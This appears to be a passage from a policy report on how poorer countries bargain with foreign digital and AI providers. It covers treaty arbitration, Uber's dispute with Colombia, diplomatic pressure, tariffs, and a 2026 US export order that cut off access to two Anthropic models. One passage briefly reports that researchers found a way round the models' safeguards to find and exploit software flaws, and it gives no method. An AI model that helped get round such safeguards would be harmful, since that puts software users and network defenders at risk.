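A ministry that keeps a second supplier ready still has to deal with the suppliers' home governments. They can press the host government on a company's behalf, through investment treaties, embassies and tariffs, or they can restrict what the company may sell abroad. Uber got some help of the first kind, and no home government stopped a ride-hailing company from operating in the countries where these disputes took place. Restriction has already happened with AI, when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers worldwide.

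### Suing a state under a treaty

Many trade and investment agreements let a company from one member country take another member's government to international arbitration. The company does not need its own government's permission, so the treaty works as home-government support granted in advance. A tribunal usually has three arbitrators, one named by the company, one named by the state, and a third who presides. Most tribunals follow the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank Group, or those of the United Nations' trade law commission. The arbitrators first decide whether the treaty covers the company and its investment, then whether the state broke the treaty. They can award money but do not normally cancel a law or lift a ban on an app.

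Most investment treaties require the state to pay compensation if it expropriates an investment, to treat the investor as well as it treats local companies and those from third countries, and to give it "fair and equitable" treatment, a vague standard that prohibits arbitrary conduct. Muchlinski (2020), in *Regulating multinational digital platform enterprises*, has no doubt that these treaties protect Uber as an investor. A host government risks a claim for expropriation if it shuts Uber down, and a claim for discrimination if it writes rules to shield local taxis. Muchlinski adds that governments may still hold Uber to the rules that apply to every taxi operator.

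A digital company's investment is less clear. Uber's *Notice of Dispute under the United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2019) listed as investments a local subsidiary for marketing and support, Uber's shares in it, the right to license the app and the brand, and the contracts with riders and drivers. An AI provider that sells subscriptions from abroad has only licensing rights and customer contracts, and a tribunal might not accept them as an investment in the country. A data centre would almost certainly count. Where a treaty applies, its owner could bring a claim against a government that ended a tax holiday early, which would reduce the government's leverage over the owner.

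### Uber's claim against Colombia

Uber's lawyer wrote to President Duque on 30 December 2019, ten days after the competition authority ordered the service to stop. Uber argued that the taxi company had sued too late, and that the authority had published its order on the last day of the courts' calendar to prevent an immediate review. It also complained that its competitors were still operating and called the order to block the app an act of censorship. Uber asked for a meeting and said it intended to go to arbitration if talks failed.

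Uber could hardly have turned its threat into a case while the order was in force. According to the news site Colombia Reports, Camilo Gómez, who was responsible for defending the Colombian state in court, said that an investor must seek a settlement for six months before going to ICSID. Six months from the order was 20 June 2020, two days after the Bogotá tribunal reversed it on the first of Uber's arguments. An arbitral tribunal might also have refused to judge a ruling that Colombia's own courts could still correct.

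UNCTAD's *Colombia* lists seventeen treaty cases that investors began against the country between 2019 and 2025, none of them brought by Uber. UNCTAD is the United Nations trade and development body. American investors brought five of the cases under the agreement that Uber invoked. They lost three, and two are pending. One of the losing investors had run Colombia's ".co" internet domain and claimed 350 million dollars when the government did not renew its concession. Investors from other countries won two of the seventeen cases, receiving 4.5 million of the 90 million dollars they had claimed in one and 9.4 million of 40.3 million in the other.

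Colombia's expected loss was probably far below Uber's estimate of more than 250 million dollars in damages. If officials gave Uber a one-in-five chance of winning a tenth of that sum, for example, the expected award was about 5 million dollars, and defending the case might have cost another 5 million. That was enough reason to prefer a settlement, but not to give up regulating the company.

Argoty Pantoja and Reyes Díaz think that Colombia upset the expectations Uber had relied on when it invested, because no authority had questioned or punished its business before 2019. But they also record that the transport ministry repeatedly called the platform illegal, and the transport regulator had fined Uber's subsidiary in 2015. They acknowledge that newer treaties give investors' expectations less weight.

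In *Investor-State Dispute Settlement in the Digital Economy*, Ginsburg (2019) wrote that no dispute between a foreign technology investor and a host government had yet reached a tribunal, and expected that to change. The ".co" case later reached one, but no ride-hailing company seems to have taken a claim to a ruling. Ginsburg, who has advised both companies and governments, wants arbitrators to ask whether a rule serves its aim, whether a milder rule would do, and whether the harm to the investor outweighs the public benefit. Colombia's order would do badly on the second question, since São Paulo had shown that a city could accredit and charge the apps instead. But the order came from Colombia's competition authority, which was deciding a lawsuit and could not write a licensing scheme.

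### Help from ambassadors

On 4 February 2020, three days after Uber closed in Colombia, the American ambassador, Philip Goldberg, told a business audience in Bogotá that the case affected the investment climate for American companies. According to Colombia Reports' *US backs Uber in dispute with Colombia* (2020), he was concerned that an American company had to close while competitors with apparently the same business model kept operating. Gamba reported for the Anadolu news agency that the remarks were poorly received in Colombia, which gets about a fifth of its foreign investment from the United States.

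The ambassador's speech may have added to the pressure, but Duque had said the day before that Uber was welcome if it competed on equal terms with local companies. Uber returned sixteen days after the speech with a contract that needed no concession from the government.

The Uber Files contain more evidence of attempts to enlist diplomats than of results. ICIJ found a five-page memo that Brian Worth, Uber's first in-house lobbyist, wrote in 2014, titled "Leveraging the U.S. government to support Uber's international business". Uber's lobbyists and advisers, several of whom had worked for President Obama, sought out American ambassadors in Germany and France.

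The fullest account concerns Israel, a rich country outside the Global South. When its transport ministry opened a criminal investigation in 2015, Uber hired Covington, the law firm that later wrote the letter to Colombia. *Uber Lobbied Israeli, U.S. Ambassadors to Halt Criminal Probe* (Blau, 2022) describes how a former American diplomat at the firm contacted Dan Shapiro, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv. Shapiro asked where Uber was registered and whether it was really an American company, a reasonable question because Uber ran its foreign operations through the Netherlands. The former diplomat reported that Shapiro wanted to help but had to be careful in a criminal case.

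The emails do not show what Shapiro then did, and a lawyer writing to a client had reason to make the conversation sound promising. Israel still charged Uber in 2017, though on evidence gathered later. The ministry eventually suspended the case in return for a fine of 112,000 shekels, roughly 30,000 dollars.

### Tariffs and digital rules

Tariffs give a home government far more bargaining power than a speech by its ambassador. In July 2025 the United States opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices that covered digital trade and electronic payments. The same month, as part of a tariff deal, Indonesia agreed to recognise American protection of personal data as adequate, which makes it easier for companies to move Indonesians' data to the United States. In October 2025 Malaysia promised not to require American social media and cloud companies to pay 6 per cent of their local revenue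 into a domestic fund.

These disputes were not about ride-hailing or AI models, but a government would use the same kinds of rule on an AI provider. If the companies earned $1 billion in Malaysia (an invented figure), the charge would raise $60 million a year. Malaysia exports more than $40 billion of goods a year to the United States, so each percentage point of tariff costs its exporters and their customers about $400 million. A finance minister would drop the charge to avoid even a small tariff. Such promises may not last, because in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them.

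Dependence on one export market can shape a government's choices even if nobody makes a threat. The World Bank's chapter *AI's Political Impact* compares AI with genetically modified crops around 2000, when countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international protocol on the crops' safety early, while those closer to the United States ratified it late or not at all. The chapter also notes that Latin America sends a disproportionate share of its exports to the United States, while developing countries in East Asia sell about as much to China. A Mexican or Colombian regulator therefore has more reason than an Indonesian one to worry about the US government's reaction to a rule on an American AI company.

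### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had recently released to the public, or the more specialised Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

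Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. Businesses that had built the two models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, the model most foreign customers used.

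Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes this to safeguards Anthropic had added. Fable 5 returned to customers abroad on 1 July, after nineteen days, with tighter limits on what it would do. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American institutions.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

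The government did not publish its order or its reasons. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. The method could reportedly have made the AI find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no provider can yet make safeguards that can't be bypassed, so the government's standard would stop nearly every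 new release in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check either side's case. The controls ended once the company had strengthened its safeguards, which suggests that security was a real concern but does not show that a worldwide ban was necessary.

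The order was also legally unusual. The department often sends exporters private letters saying that a sale needs a licence, for example to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk that February.

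According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without handing over the technology, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which implies that the department did not yet have that power. One customer, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled.

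These objections came from an American company, an American law firm and an American customer. A health ministry in Nairobi would have had little chance to add its own before access returned. An investment treaty tribunal would not have helped it either, because such treaties protect investors, and a customer who loses a foreign service has not invested in the country that cut it off.

### A provider that cannot promise supply

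A host government normally bargains with a company over things the company controls, but after June 2026 it also has to determine who is able to keep each promise.

| What the host government wants | Who can promise it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stable price | The provider | The contract expires |
| Limits on the use of citizens' data | The provider | A breach that officials cannot see |
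| Notice before a model is withdrawn | The provider | Its home government orders an immediate stop |
| Access during a security scare | The home government | Officials change their minds |
| Continued use of an open-weight model it already runs | No foreign party | Its own machines or staff fail |

A contract penalty discourages a provider from leaving by choice, but it can't keep the service running if the provider's home government orders it to stop. Suppose a ministry demands a million dollars if the service ends, and both sides see a one-in-ten chance each year of such an order. The provider would want about 100,000 dollars more a year to accept the clause. The ministry would in effect be buying insurance at cost, and would still lose the service on the day of the order.

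Uber and the American ambassador had both wanted Colombia to reopen the service, but the June 2026 order put Anthropic and its foreign customers on the same side against the company's home government. A host government may therefore find a provider a useful ally in Washington, though the provider will give priority to its largest customers.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that anyone will fully trust the guarantees of access they recommend, and they cite satellite navigation as a precedent. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and India built a regional one with far less money. Most countries in the Global South cannot build their own frontier AI, so an imperfect guarantee is worth more to them than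 to Europe.

Such a guarantee could be modelled on the exemption of 26 June, in which the Commerce Department approved named organisations and their foreign staff. The department could in principle approve a named health service in advance. A government negotiating a data centre or a trade deal could ask for that approval as part of the agreement. A later administration could withdraw it, but only by singling out that health service.

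The danger also depends on which model a ministry uses. The order covered Anthropic's two most capable models because of what they could do to computer networks, so a vaccination advice line that used an older Anthropic model would have kept running. The risk falls mainly on users who need the newest models, especially those who defend banks, power grids and government networks. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's defenders could lose their tools while attackers elsewhere kept theirs.

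Washington also did not use the order to bargain with other countries. It asked them for nothing and lifted the controls after the company made changes. But if the best models routinely needed licences, American officials could ask a host country to drop a digital tax or a data rule in return for a licence. China could bargain in the same way over new open-weight models.

### Access in return for alignment

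The United States also offers AI to governments it wants as partners. The American AI Exports Program, begun by a presidential order in July 2025, promotes sales of "full-stack" packages of American hardware, software and services to allies. China has run a comparable scheme, the Digital Silk Road, since 2015, building mobile networks, undersea cables, data centres and AI laboratories in developing countries. *AI's Political Impact* attributes both schemes to the pursuit of scale and influence. Each country that adopts a power's technology spreads the fixed costs over more users and makes that power's standards harder to avoid.

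A package is convenient for a ministry with few engineers, but it makes the country depend on one home government for every part. If Washington restricted the models, the chips in the country's own data centre would be useful only if its contract let it own them, or at least run other companies' models on them. Buying each part from a different country spreads the risk, although the World Bank warns that the parts may not work well together and may come with conflicting rules.

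The Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative of 2025, calls for a broader commitment. Its members aim to secure supply chains for AI from raw materials upwards, protect sensitive technology and explore joint investment. The World Bank lists fourteen signatories besides the United States, four of them in the Global South: India, the Philippines, and the rich Gulf states of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It finds that signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade much more than the United States relies on them as export markets, and suggests that this contributed to their decision to sign. It also acknowledges that some signed for the investment. Its figures cover only the signatories, so they don't show whether countries with similar ties stayed out.

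Japan and Britain had both signed the declaration by the end of 2025, but their companies lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else's. Signing may still bring a poorer country investment or a hearing in Washington, but it does not guarantee access.

### Minerals and data as bargaining assets

Several raw materials for chips and data centres come mainly from poorer countries, which might hope to trade them for access to AI. The World Bank doubts that this will work for most of them. A country that mines ore without refining it depends on whoever does, and many known deposits are too expensive to mine. China's strength in rare earths comes largely from processing, and its export controls have covered the processing technology as well as the metals.

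The Democratic Republic of Congo is a partial exception. It mines most of the world's cobalt, and after it halted exports in February 2025, the price more than doubled within the year. But Chinese companies refine most of that cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. The halt also cost Congo export income, and a country with a twentieth of the world's supply would have lost that income without raising the price. Even Congo may have more urgent uses for its leverage than AI, such as getting help to end the war in its east.

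Data is an even weaker asset. Developers want text and speech in languages their models handle badly, and companies also value access to the people who produce them. But the World Bank notes that data in many developing countries is scattered among government offices and informal businesses, and divided among dozens or hundreds of languages. Many of these languages have too few speakers to justify a specialised model. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could offer more by pooling their Swahili records than any could alone, provided none sold separately.

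A developer needs to copy a set of records only once, whereas a mine supplies its buyer year after year. A government that trades its records for a free chatbot therefore has little left to withhold when the free period ends. It would do better to license new recordings and documents a year at a time and ask in return for something it can keep, such as a copy of any model trained on them.
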